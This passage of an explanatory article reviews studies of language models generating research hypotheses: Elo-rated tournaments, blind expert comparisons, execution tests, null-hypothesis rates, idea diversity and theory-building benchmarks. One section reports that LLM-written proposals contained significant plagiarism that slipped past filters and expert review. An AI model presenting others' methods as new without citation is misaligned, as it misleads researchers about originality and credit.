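Suppose the hypothesis about house prices has already won some matches and is rated 1,300, while the college hypothesis is new and rated 1,200. The college hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)) = 1 / 2.78, or 0.36. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, a win would add 32 × (1 − 0.36) = 20.5 points to its rating, raising it to 1,220.5 and lowering its rival's to 1,279.5. If the house-price hypothesis won instead, it would gain only 11.5 points and the college hypothesis would lose 11.5, because that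 result was expected.

A rating therefore measures how often the judge prefers a hypothesis to others in the pool. If the judge likes long explanations, hypotheses with long explanations will get higher ratings. Gottweis and colleagues found that, on average across 203 research goals, ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a problem. On 15 hard biomedical goals, the system's hypotheses eventually received higher ratings than the "best guess" of the experts who had set the goals. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings are not based on an independent standard of truth.

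The experts were less enthusiastic. For 11 of the goals, they ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three plain models from 2024 and early 2025, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system ranked at random would average 2.5.

Laboratory tests give firmer evidence about particular hypotheses. Cancer specialists picked five existing drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues then asked the system for drugs with no earlier evidence against this disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times more potent against one line of leukaemia cells than against a non-cancerous control line, but two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control.

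In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. In two days, Co-Scientist gave the same answer as its top-ranked hypothesis. The result is impressive, though the microbiologists had supplied a question that they already knew had a good answer.

### What experts thought of AI ideas before and after trying them

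In 2024, Si and colleagues ran the first large blind comparison of research ideas by experts and an LLM. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, to write one idea each on a topic such as factual accuracy or bias in language models. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics using the same template. Another LLM rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts reviewed them.

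The agent fetched up to 120 papers on a topic and generated 4,000 short ideas. It discarded near-duplicates, meaning any idea whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of an earlier idea, which left only about 200. It ranked these in five rounds of a Swiss tournament, in which each idea is paired with others that have a similar number of wins and scores a point for each victory.

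Reviewers gave the agent's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be chance. The overall scores were also close, at 4.85 for the agent and 4.68 for the experts.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea at about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and found 56 per cent agreement on which ideas were among the best and worst, where guessing would give 50. Reviewers' overall scores rose with novelty and excitement and were almost unrelated to feasibility.

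In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from an AI agent. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, without saying where it came from. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 experts then reviewed blind.

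| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, which wiped out their early lead. The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects the gap could be due to chance. It becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but several reviews of the same project are hardly independent. The safer conclusion is that experts' ratings of an untried idea were a poor guide to how the project would turn out, and were much too generous for AI ideas.

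Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, and none of the studies described here repeats the 2025 experiment at the same scale with models from late 2026. But researchers have started testing models' ideas and giving the models the results. For *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that turns ideas into code, runs the code and returns a score. In each round, the model combined ideas that had beaten the baseline and proposed new ones.

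On one task, training a small model to do mathematics, the search raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent within ten rounds, compared with 68.8 per cent for the best student in a Stanford course. On the other, training a small language model quickly, it cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. This approach only works when a computer can score each idea in minutes or hours, so it wouldn't suit the sociologist, who can't test hypotheses by closing a few hundred colleges.

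### Ideas copied from existing papers

Poor experimental results can explain why the AI ideas lost points for effectiveness in 2025, but they explain less well why the same ideas also lost a full point for novelty. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they had a finished paper to read.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to check LLM-written research proposals for plagiarism. The experts found significant levels of it. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for the task. Some plagiarised content had passed several layers of filtering and expert review, so blind novelty ratings are weak protection against plagiarism.

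In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews of human and AI ideas linked to an existing paper to argue that a proposal wasn't new. People reinvent published ideas too, which is the best reason for caution about accusing models of plagiarism. To know whether models are worse, experts would have to search just as hard for the sources of human proposals. But a model can certainly reproduce a method without citing it, and a user who doesn't know the original paper is unlikely to notice.

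### Scientists judge hypotheses for their own puzzles

Bao and colleagues put the question to the people most likely to know the earlier work. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers that researchers post online before journal publication), all from after 2023. Of these, 68 per cent were in biology, 20 in medicine, 9 in social science and 3 in chemistry. They left out the main preprint site for computing and mathematics, partly because its papers are common in training data and a model might have memorised their hypotheses.

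1. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses from each paper, along with the central puzzle and some factual background.
2. A filter discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence too similar to one of those hypotheses.
3. Each of 26 models received the puzzle and background, and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. The author of the paper received five of the models' hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them.

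Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier work with AI, but may have differed in their opinion of AI.

Unlike the reviewers in the studies by Si and colleagues, the respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI. They also rated only the models' hypotheses, not their own. Their ratings therefore show how the AI hypotheses compare with one another, but not whether scientists would have preferred the human ones in a blind test. The comparisons between humans and models come from analysing the texts.

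Nineteen of the 26 models were chat models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, and seven were reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and two deep-research agents. All date from 2025 or earlier. Each answered once, with no criticism or revision, so the results may not apply to systems like Co-Scientist.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

Every statistical test has a default assumption of no effect, which the researcher usually hopes to reject. A substantive null hypothesis is different, because the researcher expects the effect to be absent. An example is "The closure of the college makes no difference to how many young people return", which is interesting only because people expect the opposite.

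One puzzle in the survey material was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would not change those feelings, because hostility between parties rests on stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that seeing more opposing content would reduce hostility. The hypothesis from o3, a reasoning model, was that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

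In a sample of 10,000 papers, Bao and colleagues found that human authors proposed a null hypothesis in only 0.8 per cent, and every model did so less often.

| Source | Papers per 10,000 with a null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 |
| o3 | 2 |
| o1 | 1 |
| Deep-research agent | 1 |

The reasoning models did well on diversity but were among the least likely to propose a null hypothesis. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

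The gap remained in several checks, including one in which the models received the paper's introduction, with the giveaway sentences removed, instead of the short puzzle. It also appeared with 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint and were very unlikely to be in the training data. For these articles, the human rate was about 1 per cent and no model exceeded 0.35 per cent.

It is less clear why models avoid nulls. Journals publish fewer null results, so models are trained on fewer of them. Bao and colleagues also tested whether later training to please users was a cause by comparing three models before and after it. Two proposed 71 and 91 per cent fewer nulls afterwards, but the third proposed 3 per cent more. The prompt's request for "publishable" hypotheses may also have contributed, because a model that has learned that journals favour positive results could respond by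 predicting an effect.

The human authors also knew their field from experience and may have had preliminary results, advantages that no prompt could remove. A researcher whose pilot study found no effect has good reason to predict none. Some authors may also have worded their hypotheses after seeing the final data, since the models were compared with finished papers. The gap is therefore good evidence that models seldom suggest null results unprompted, but weaker evidence that they reason worse about the absence of an effect than a person would with the same information.

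### How different the hypotheses are

Bao and colleagues compared hypotheses by their embeddings. They subtracted the embedding of the puzzle and background from that of each hypothesis, because hypotheses about the same puzzle share many words. The result is the direction in which each hypothesis departs from its starting point. Bao and colleagues then measured how widely these directions varied for each model and for the human authors.

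The chat models gave similar answers to one another, and hypotheses from the same company's models were no more alike than those from different companies, so a researcher who asks three chatbots for ideas may get less variety than expected. The reasoning models' hypotheses were more varied, with a spread of 0.15 against 0.09 for the chat models in one version of the analysis. The order was the same with other embeddings and methods.

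The reasoning models and the human authors did not differ significantly in diversity. This result rests on seven models and does not prove that the two groups are equal, but it does count against the idea that language models must always converge on the same few hypotheses. It concerns answers to many separate puzzles that people had already chosen. Tang and Yang instead measured how widely agents spread out when they can choose their own direction within a research area. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also compares whole collections of ideas with those in human papers.

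### What makes a scientist want to pursue an idea

Because some people give high marks to everything, Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, they rated their willingness to pursue it 0.31 points higher, with the other ratings held equal. The figures for feasibility and novelty were 0.13 and 0.12. If the sociologist rated one idea two points more probable but two points less novel than another, and the ideas were otherwise alike, the sociologist would be about 0.4 points more willing to pursue the more probable one.

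Scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. They were more willing to pursue these hypotheses, even after the analysis controlled for those ratings. This preference could be bias, or it could be sensible, because scientists have the equipment and skills for work like their own.

Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue the AI hypotheses, although both groups gave the hypotheses similar ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. With those ratings held equal, willingness differed by only 0.16 points on the nine-point scale between the least and most cited scientists in a field. A dislike of AI may be part of the reason, since all the scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, and senior scientists may also have had less time to pursue them.

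Social scientists gave the models' hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. They were also the least willing to pursue the hypotheses, scoring about 0.23 points below medical researchers. Most of that gap came from senior researchers. Among the third of respondents with the fewest citations for their field, no two fields differed by more than 0.08 points, while among the most cited third, medical researchers and social scientists differed by 0.37 points.

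Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in social science because its scholars work with competing theories, so there is no standard answer for a model to learn. An economist and a sociologist may both have good explanations for the empty town, yet neither may think much of the other's. Bao and colleagues rule out the possibility that models have seen too little of the vocabulary, since phrases from the social science puzzles were more common in a sample of training text than those from biology or chemistry. But they haven't tested their own explanation, and social scientists may just be harsher markers.

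These preferences affect which AI-generated hypotheses scientists choose. Even if a reasoning model offered a wide range, a scientist who picked the most probable and familiar ones would end up with a narrow set. LLM judges are not a ready substitute for scientists, because their ratings agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings.

### Fewer null statements in 39 million papers

If researchers are adopting hypotheses from models that avoid nulls, the published literature might change. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 per cent of the abstracts in medicine and 77 per cent in social science contained no null statement, whether a prediction or a result.

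The share had been falling before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, perhaps because of reforms that encouraged researchers to register their plans and report failures. It then rose sharply in both fields, more so in medicine, where more of the research involves AI. The average position of each field's papers in embedding space also began to shift faster. Medical papers spread out briefly and then drew closer together.

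The timing fits the survey, but the connection to hypothesis generation is weak. Only about one paper in a hundred proposes a null hypothesis, while about a quarter of abstracts contain a null statement. Most of these statements must therefore report results. Even if null hypotheses disappeared, that alone could raise the share of papers without null statements by only about one percentage point.

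AI could still be involved in other ways, such as by drawing researchers towards topics with very large data sets, where even tiny effects reach statistical significance. Chatbot editing alone seems an unlikely cause. When Bao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content, null statements remained as common as before. The analysis doesn't distinguish papers whose authors used AI from the rest.

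## How widely the ideas range

Suppose an agent gives the sociologist a thousand proposals about the two towns, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one is right is more than 99.99 per cent (1 − 0.99^1000). If all thousand are versions of the college hypothesis, they are right or wrong together, and the chance stays close to 1 per cent. A reviewer who scored the proposals one at a time could give both collections the same marks, because range can only be judged across a whole collection.

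Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, measured how much worse agents did when their ideas were less varied. They used 22 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and ran the agents on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They compared their normal prompts, which encouraged varied ideas, with altered prompts that encouraged similar ones. With the altered prompts, the share of attempts that earned a medal fell from 45.5 to 38.6 per cent for one agent design and from 47.0 to 38.6 per cent for another. About half of the drop came from two contests in which the agents kept trying to build the same model and running out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes failed with that model too, but they also tried other approaches. An agent that was better at programming would benefit less from having these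 alternatives.

### Agents against a whole field

Tang and Yang compared the range of machine-written ideas with that of published research. The first version of their paper, from May 2026, covered 37,802 ideas in AI and machine learning. The revised version covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, on topics from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They identified the areas by grouping papers that cite the same earlier work. They drew 11,520 sets of five seed papers and ran four small models in all five set-ups on every set. GPT-5.4 was too expensive for that, so they ran it only 2,400 times, always starting from papers from 2022.

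Proposals and published abstracts differ in form, which could distort a comparison of embeddings. Tang and Yang therefore had Gemma 4, one of the small models, extract the research question and method from each text, and they embedded only those extracts.

Their first measure is breadth. For n ideas in the same area,

Breadth = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × the sum, over all pairs, of (1 − cosine)

The fraction is one divided by the number of pairs, so breadth is the average cosine distance between ideas. For example, suppose three ideas have embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each has length 1, so the cosines are the sums of products: 0.8, 0 and 0.6. Subtracting these from 1 gives distances of 0.2, 1 and 0.4. Their total is 1.6, and multiplying by 2/6 gives a breadth of 0.53. Adding a copy of the second idea adds distances of 0.2, 0 and 0.4. The total rises to 2.2, but there are now six pairs,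 so breadth falls to 0.37. The copy doesn't change the range of the ideas, so low breadth can reflect repetition as well as a small range.

Machine-written ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers from the same areas. The machine-written ideas had lower breadth in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

The second measure is distance from the seed papers. Tang and Yang add up the five seed embeddings and scale the result to length 1, which gives a centre, c. Then

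Distance = 1 − cosine(idea, c)

The average was 0.322 for machine-written ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds. The formula gives low values to ideas that combine seeds, however original the combination. If the only seeds were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centre would be (0.71, 0.71), and each seed would lie 0.29 from it. An idea at (0.8, 0.6), which mixes the two, would lie only 0.01 away.

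For the third measure, Tang and Yang list the most frequent tenth of the keywords in a field's papers from the following year. They pool the keywords from a group of ideas and calculate

Coverage = listed keywords that appear in the pool / all listed keywords

Machine-written ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the keywords, while the human follow-on papers covered 36.5 per cent.

The fourth measure estimates citations, which an unpublished idea can't have. Each human paper gets the score

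s = log(1 + citations) − the average of log(1 + citations) for other papers from the same area and year

An idea's score is the average s of the 20 human papers nearest to it. Machine-written ideas scored 0.387, compared with 0.492 for human follow-on papers. Zero is average for the area and year, so both lay near papers with more citations than usual.

This is the weakest of the four results. When Tang and Yang tested the method on 16,500 human papers, the neighbours' scores correlated at only 0.155 with the paper's own. The human average of 0.492 also comes from the papers' own citations, so human and AI work were not scored in the same way.

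### What agent design and literature search changed

| Set-up | Breadth | Distance from seeds | Keyword coverage | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% | 0.423 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% | 0.412 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% | 0.427 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% | 0.411 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% | 0.424 |
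| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% | 0.492 |

The single prompt, which had no literature search, produced the ideas closest to the seeds, so searching seems to help an agent move away from its starting point. But the single prompt covered more of the next year's keywords than any of the agents did, so moving further from the seeds did not bring ideas closer to the topics that people took up. The citation scores hardly differ between set-ups. All five are higher than the pooled figure of 0.387, which suggests that this figure overstates the gap.

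Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from the seed papers but had the lowest breadth. Its prompt may explain both results. The developers built it for machine-learning research, and the prompt instructs the agents to specify which machine-learning models to use. Tang and Yang kept that wording in all 12 fields, so even a proposal on rural sociology had to include a machine-learning model. This would make the ideas less like the seed papers and more like one another. The instruction can't explain the whole shortfall in breadth, because the single prompt, ResearchAgent and Co-Scientist didn't include it and still produced less breadth than the human papers.

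GPT-5.4, the model with no citation gap (0.472 against 0.464 for humans), had the narrowest range (0.518 against 0.585). It also stayed closer to the seeds than the four small models did (0.289). Its keyword coverage was only 7.3 per cent, against 14.2 per cent for humans in that comparison. Both figures are low, probably because a smaller pool of texts contains fewer keywords.

Tang and Yang also examined what was new in each idea. Only 10.5 per cent had a research question that was absent from the seed papers, while 90.4 per cent had a new method. In the town project, an agent that followed this pattern would keep the question of why young people don't return but propose a new method, such as tracking them with mobile-phone data. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in the natural sciences. Three LLMs that repeated the labelling all agreed on about three quarters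 of the ideas. Tang and Yang don't report these figures for the human follow-on papers, which may also usually keep the old question.

### Whether the result holds up

It is unfair to compare the range of one model, or one laboratory, with that of a whole research area, which contains the work of many teams with different training, data and equipment. Tang and Yang's data allow a partial correction. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, so mixing models closes about a third of the gap with human papers. Published papers have also already gone through selection, which the data cannot correct for.

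Four of the five models were small, and embeddings may reflect wording or style as well as substance, even after Gemma 4's extraction. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* avoids both problems. It compares 11,683 ideas from published papers in machine learning and natural science with ideas from nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each published paper, the models received the titles and abstracts of four to eight related earlier papers. An LLM then classified every idea by research gap and by contribution, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

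The models proposed connecting separate bodies of research more often than the humans did. Between 47 and 64 per cent of their ideas, depending on the model, started from the claim that two bodies of work were disconnected, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. Between 23 and 39 per cent offered a synthesis as the main contribution, compared with 5 per cent for humans. For example, a model might propose uniting research on transport with research on family ties. Human ideas more often replaced one part of an existing approach or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had confused, such as young people leaving and young people not returning.

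The prompt's request for gaps across the papers may have encouraged such bridges, but the preference persisted with other wordings. Summaries of the full papers didn't help the two models that received them. Vague writing doesn't explain the preference either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the human ones for naming a precise bottleneck. So the narrowness does not depend on small models or on embeddings. However, the human ideas in the comparison still come from published papers, and an LLM chose the related papers after seeing the finished human idea.

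The keyword measure is weaker evidence, because an agent that proposed only fashionable topics would score well on it without broadening a field.

### Varied answers to few questions

A model can give many different answers to each question and still ask very few questions, so the evidence above is compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models matched human authors in diversity. That finding concerns answers to puzzles that people had already chosen. Asked why young people don't return, a reasoning model might suggest rents, trains, family ties and the closed college, a list as varied as a sociologist's. Tang and Yang's agents were free to change the question but mostly kept the one in the seed papers.

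Scientists' preference for probable, familiar suggestions can't explain Tang and Yang's result, since no scientist chose among the agents' ideas. How people use AI may matter more to the results of a study of 41.3 million papers, described in UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the volume of topics studied, as its users moved towards areas with plentiful data. The study covers AI tools in general, so it provides little evidence about idea generators in particular.

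The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning widens the range of a model's ideas. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* covers over 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each generated from a keyword. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the embedding distance between ideas on the same keyword by 13 to 36 per cent. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, switching on reasoning made the kinds of idea less varied. The share that started from a disconnection rose from 50 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

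The two results came from different models and starting material, but both could be true even of the same ideas. "Combine migration research with housing economics" and "combine migration research with network theory" may be far apart as embeddings, yet both take the same approach of combining migration research with another field.

### Ways to widen the range

Language models produce a wider range of ideas when given different sets of papers than when asked again with the same prompt. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used ten downloadable models to generate 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. They prompted the models with either a topic alone or a topic plus eight papers, and they selected the papers in five ways. In the main comparison, ideas generated from the same eight papers were 5.6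 to 17.9 per cent less diverse than ideas from the topic alone. When they pooled ideas from ten different sets of papers, four of the five selection methods gave 10.2 to 18.1 per cent more diversity than the topic alone. The fifth method followed chains of citations and kept returning similar sets, and it made almost no difference to diversity.

Wang and colleagues investigated why one set of papers narrows the ideas by removing the papers one at a time and measuring how much the model's word-by-word predictions of its own idea changed. In 79 per cent of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the largest influence on any part of the proposal. The order of the papers also mattered. The first paper in the list had 22 to 35 per cent of the total influence, even after the list was shuffled, whereas an equal share would be 12.5 per cent. A sociologist who always pastes in the same five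 abstracts in the same order will probably get ideas that resemble the first one.

Literature may be adding less variety to models' ideas than it used to. Models from 2026 produced more varied ideas from a topic alone than their 2025 predecessors did, and on average literature no longer added diversity. It did give the newer models a larger advantage in quality, according to an LLM judge. However, the judge's scores agreed only weakly with those of three doctoral students (0.31), and nobody carried out the ideas.

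Prompts can also widen the range of ideas. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, which encourages less likely answers. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* found that this technique at low reasoning effort produced ideas at least as diverse, as measured by embeddings, as an ordinary prompt did at high effort, with at least 80 per cent less reasoning text per idea. Quality ratings from LLM judges did not detectably fall. It is still unclear whether the extra distance between embeddings reflects a scientifically meaningful difference between the ideas.

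Adding more agents has had mixed results. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each increased the diversity of ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that diversity falls when some agents have authority over others. This may be another reason for Agent Laboratory's low breadth, since its "postdoc" agent directs its "PhD student" agent.

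Developers can also train a model to produce a wider range of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that further training raised Qwen3-8B's coverage of seven research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 would mean an even spread. The increase is equivalent to about 1.4 extra paradigms. Without random swaps of the model's actions early in training, coverage was 0.099 lower, so some of the gain probably came from making the model try actions it would not have chosen.

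*IDEAgent* (2026) treats idea generation as a search for range and quality at once, because a wide range of poor ideas is of little use. A sociologist could do something similar by hand by discarding the unsound proposals, grouping the rest by research question, and keeping the best from each group.

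## Building and revising theories

"Closing a college reduces the number of young people who return" is a hypothesis, a claim about what will happen without an explanation of why. A theory adds a mechanism, the conditions under which it works, and further predictions that could fail. In the sociologist's theory, teenagers who have to study elsewhere form ties there, and those ties keep them away unless there is a quick train home. If that is right, the closure should make no difference to people who had already finished their courses, and little difference to teenagers who commuted to the next town's college and slept at home.

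A different theory could start from the same hypothesis. The college may have been a large employer, and its closure may have removed the jobs that graduates would have come back for. Fewer people of every age should then return, including people who never studied there. Both theories predict that fewer students will return, so confirming that prediction does little to show which mechanism is at work.

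### One survey for 25 models and 73 researchers

The most direct comparison of people and models at this kind of work is Li and colleagues' September 2026 survey about papers on racial and gender inequality. The 13 available variables covered the journal's field, the number of authors, their estimated sex and race, and how often newspapers and journals had mentioned inequality in the previous three years.

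Everyone worked through race and gender in random order. For each, they chose and explained their five single variables and three pairs, and drew their theory of the single variables as a diagram with arrows. Then they saw the correct answers and could revise their theory.

To produce the correct answers, Li and colleagues used keyword lists to identify papers on each kind of inequality and compared them with about 50,000 papers that contained none of the keywords. They trained 1,000 random forests, which each combine many decision trees, on different parts of the data to tell the two groups apart. They then counted how often each variable ranked among the five most useful. They did the same for the 78 possible pairs of variables, keeping the top three, and used logistic regression to find the direction of each effect.

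This benchmark is correlational. If papers by women discuss gender inequality more often, women may choose the topic, the topic may attract female co-authors, or both women and the topic may be more common in certain disciplines. Some of the variables are crude. The researchers estimated authors' race by guessing a country of birth from the surname and applying that country's racial make-up, so a Black American called Williams may count as mostly white. A sound theory about Black scholars could score badly for that reason alone.

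### Accuracy alone and in a crowd

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the benchmark, and random guessing scores zero on average. The pooled scores come from averaging all the predictions in a group and scoring that average.

| Task | People, average | Models, average | People, pooled | Models, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single variables | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single variables | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
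| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models tied with people on two tasks and beat them on the other two. Their lead on single variables for gender is statistically significant but small, about a quarter of a variable when each correct choice is worth 0.2. Their lead on pairs for race is much larger. Each of the three choices adds a third if correct, so the models averaged 1.2 more matches than mismatches and the people about 0.4. Only the small set of topic experts did better than guessing on pairs for gender.

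Pooling the predictions put people ahead of the models on single variables. Their lead was significant for race but could be due to chance for gender. On pairs of variables, the models' pooled lead for race could also be due to chance.

People and models made some of the same mistakes. Both tended to explain papers on race by the authors' race and papers on gender by the authors' gender. Only 18 of the 98 participants chose the share of female authors as a predictor of papers on race, and only six chose the share of Asian authors for papers on gender, though both were among the strongest predictors. In the gender task, everyone who chose the combination of female authors and a social science journal expected a positive effect, but it was negative, so averaging their predictions could not correct the error.

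The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both since overtaken by newer releases from the same companies.

### Why a varied crowd can beat better individuals

Suppose three people guess how many of every hundred young leavers have returned to a town by the age of 30. The true number is 10, and the crowd's guess is the average of the three. For squared errors, the following always holds:

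(crowd's guess − truth)² = average of (each guess − truth)² − average of (each guess − crowd's guess)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the crowd's guess, plus the difference between the crowd's guess and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus a term that multiplies them together. That term averages to zero because the guesses above the crowd's guess balance those below it.

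| Guesses | Crowd's guess | Average individual error | Variance | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | (16 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 15 | (25 + 1 + 16) / 3 = 14 | 1 |
| 12, 13, 14 | 13 | (4 + 9 + 16) / 3 = 9.67 | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 | 9 |

The people who guessed 12, 13 and 14 are more accurate on average, but their guesses are all too high, so averaging hardly helps. Variety doesn't help if it comes from wild guesses. Adding a guess of 60 to the first crowd would raise its variance, but it would raise the individual errors by more, and the crowd's error would rise from 1 to about 176.

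Li and colleagues scored predictions by cosine similarity, so this identity only illustrates the effect. Their scoring has a comparable property. Every participant made the same number of choices, and it follows from the definitions that

pooled accuracy = average individual accuracy / √(average similarity)

Here the average similarity is the mean cosine between participants' predictions, including each prediction's cosine of 1 with itself. On single variables for race, it is 0.496 for the people and 0.767 for the models. Dividing each group's average individual accuracy by the square root of its similarity gives a pooled accuracy of 0.411 / 0.704 = 0.584 for the people and 0.416 / 0.876 = 0.475 for the models. Individuals in the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the people's pooled accuracy was higher entirely because they disagreed more with each other.

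Li and colleagues define the aggregation gain as pooled accuracy minus average individual accuracy. For single variables, the gain on race was 0.173 for people and 0.059 for models, and the gain on gender was 0.153 for people and 0.069 for models. Pooling did nothing for pairs of variables on gender, even though people disagreed widely. Their average accuracy was about zero, so the formula for pooled accuracy, which divides that average, also gives about zero.

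The people's advantage wasn't due to their larger number, because it remained when the researchers compared random groups of equal size. The choice of models may explain part of it. Nine of the 25 models were versions of ChatGPT and five were versions of Claude, and closely related models are likely to make similar mistakes. The people came from fields as different as psychology, mathematics and operations management. A more varied set of models might gain more from pooling, though other work on the variety of research ideas suggests that models from different companies also have much in common.

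### More elaborate theories, higher marks

The models' theories were more complicated than people's. Before seeing the results, people typically drew about five causal paths and two latent variables, while the models drew about seven paths and five latent variables. A latent variable was a concept not among the 13 measured ones, as "ties formed elsewhere" would be in the town project. After seeing the results, the models added more paths and latent variables, while people's diagrams stayed about the same size.

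Raters who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories to those of doctoral students, professors and topic experts. The LLM judge gave higher marks to theories with more causal paths, whether people or models wrote them, but the extra paths didn't make either group's theories more accurate. A more elaborate diagram is therefore probably not a sign of a better theory.

Complexity doesn't explain the whole gap in marks. Among theories of average complexity, the judge still gave the models 2.2 to 2.7 more points out of 10. The judge was GPT-5.5, and versions of it were among the models being judged, but the two professors who rated a sample also preferred the models' work. Fluent writing may have helped, since the criteria included clarity and persuasiveness.

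Li and colleagues also report that people achieved more accuracy per causal path, and call the human theories more efficient. Accuracy didn't rise with the number of paths, so this difference mostly reflects people drawing fewer of them. Simplicity is still useful in a theory because each extra path is another claim to test.

The human explanations were also more varied. On average, the embeddings of two human explanations were 2.2 times as far apart as those of two model explanations. In every condition, a clustering program placed at least 92 per cent of the models' explanations in a single dense group, but at most 32 per cent of the human ones. Some of this difference may be in prose style, but people's predictions, which contain no prose, were also more varied than the models', by 86 per cent on average.

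### Who changed their minds, and when

Li and colleagues measured revision by comparing the embedding of each explanation before and after its author saw the results. The models changed their text by 0.145 on average and the people by 0.102. People revised more when their predictions had been less accurate, while the models revised by about the same amount regardless of accuracy.

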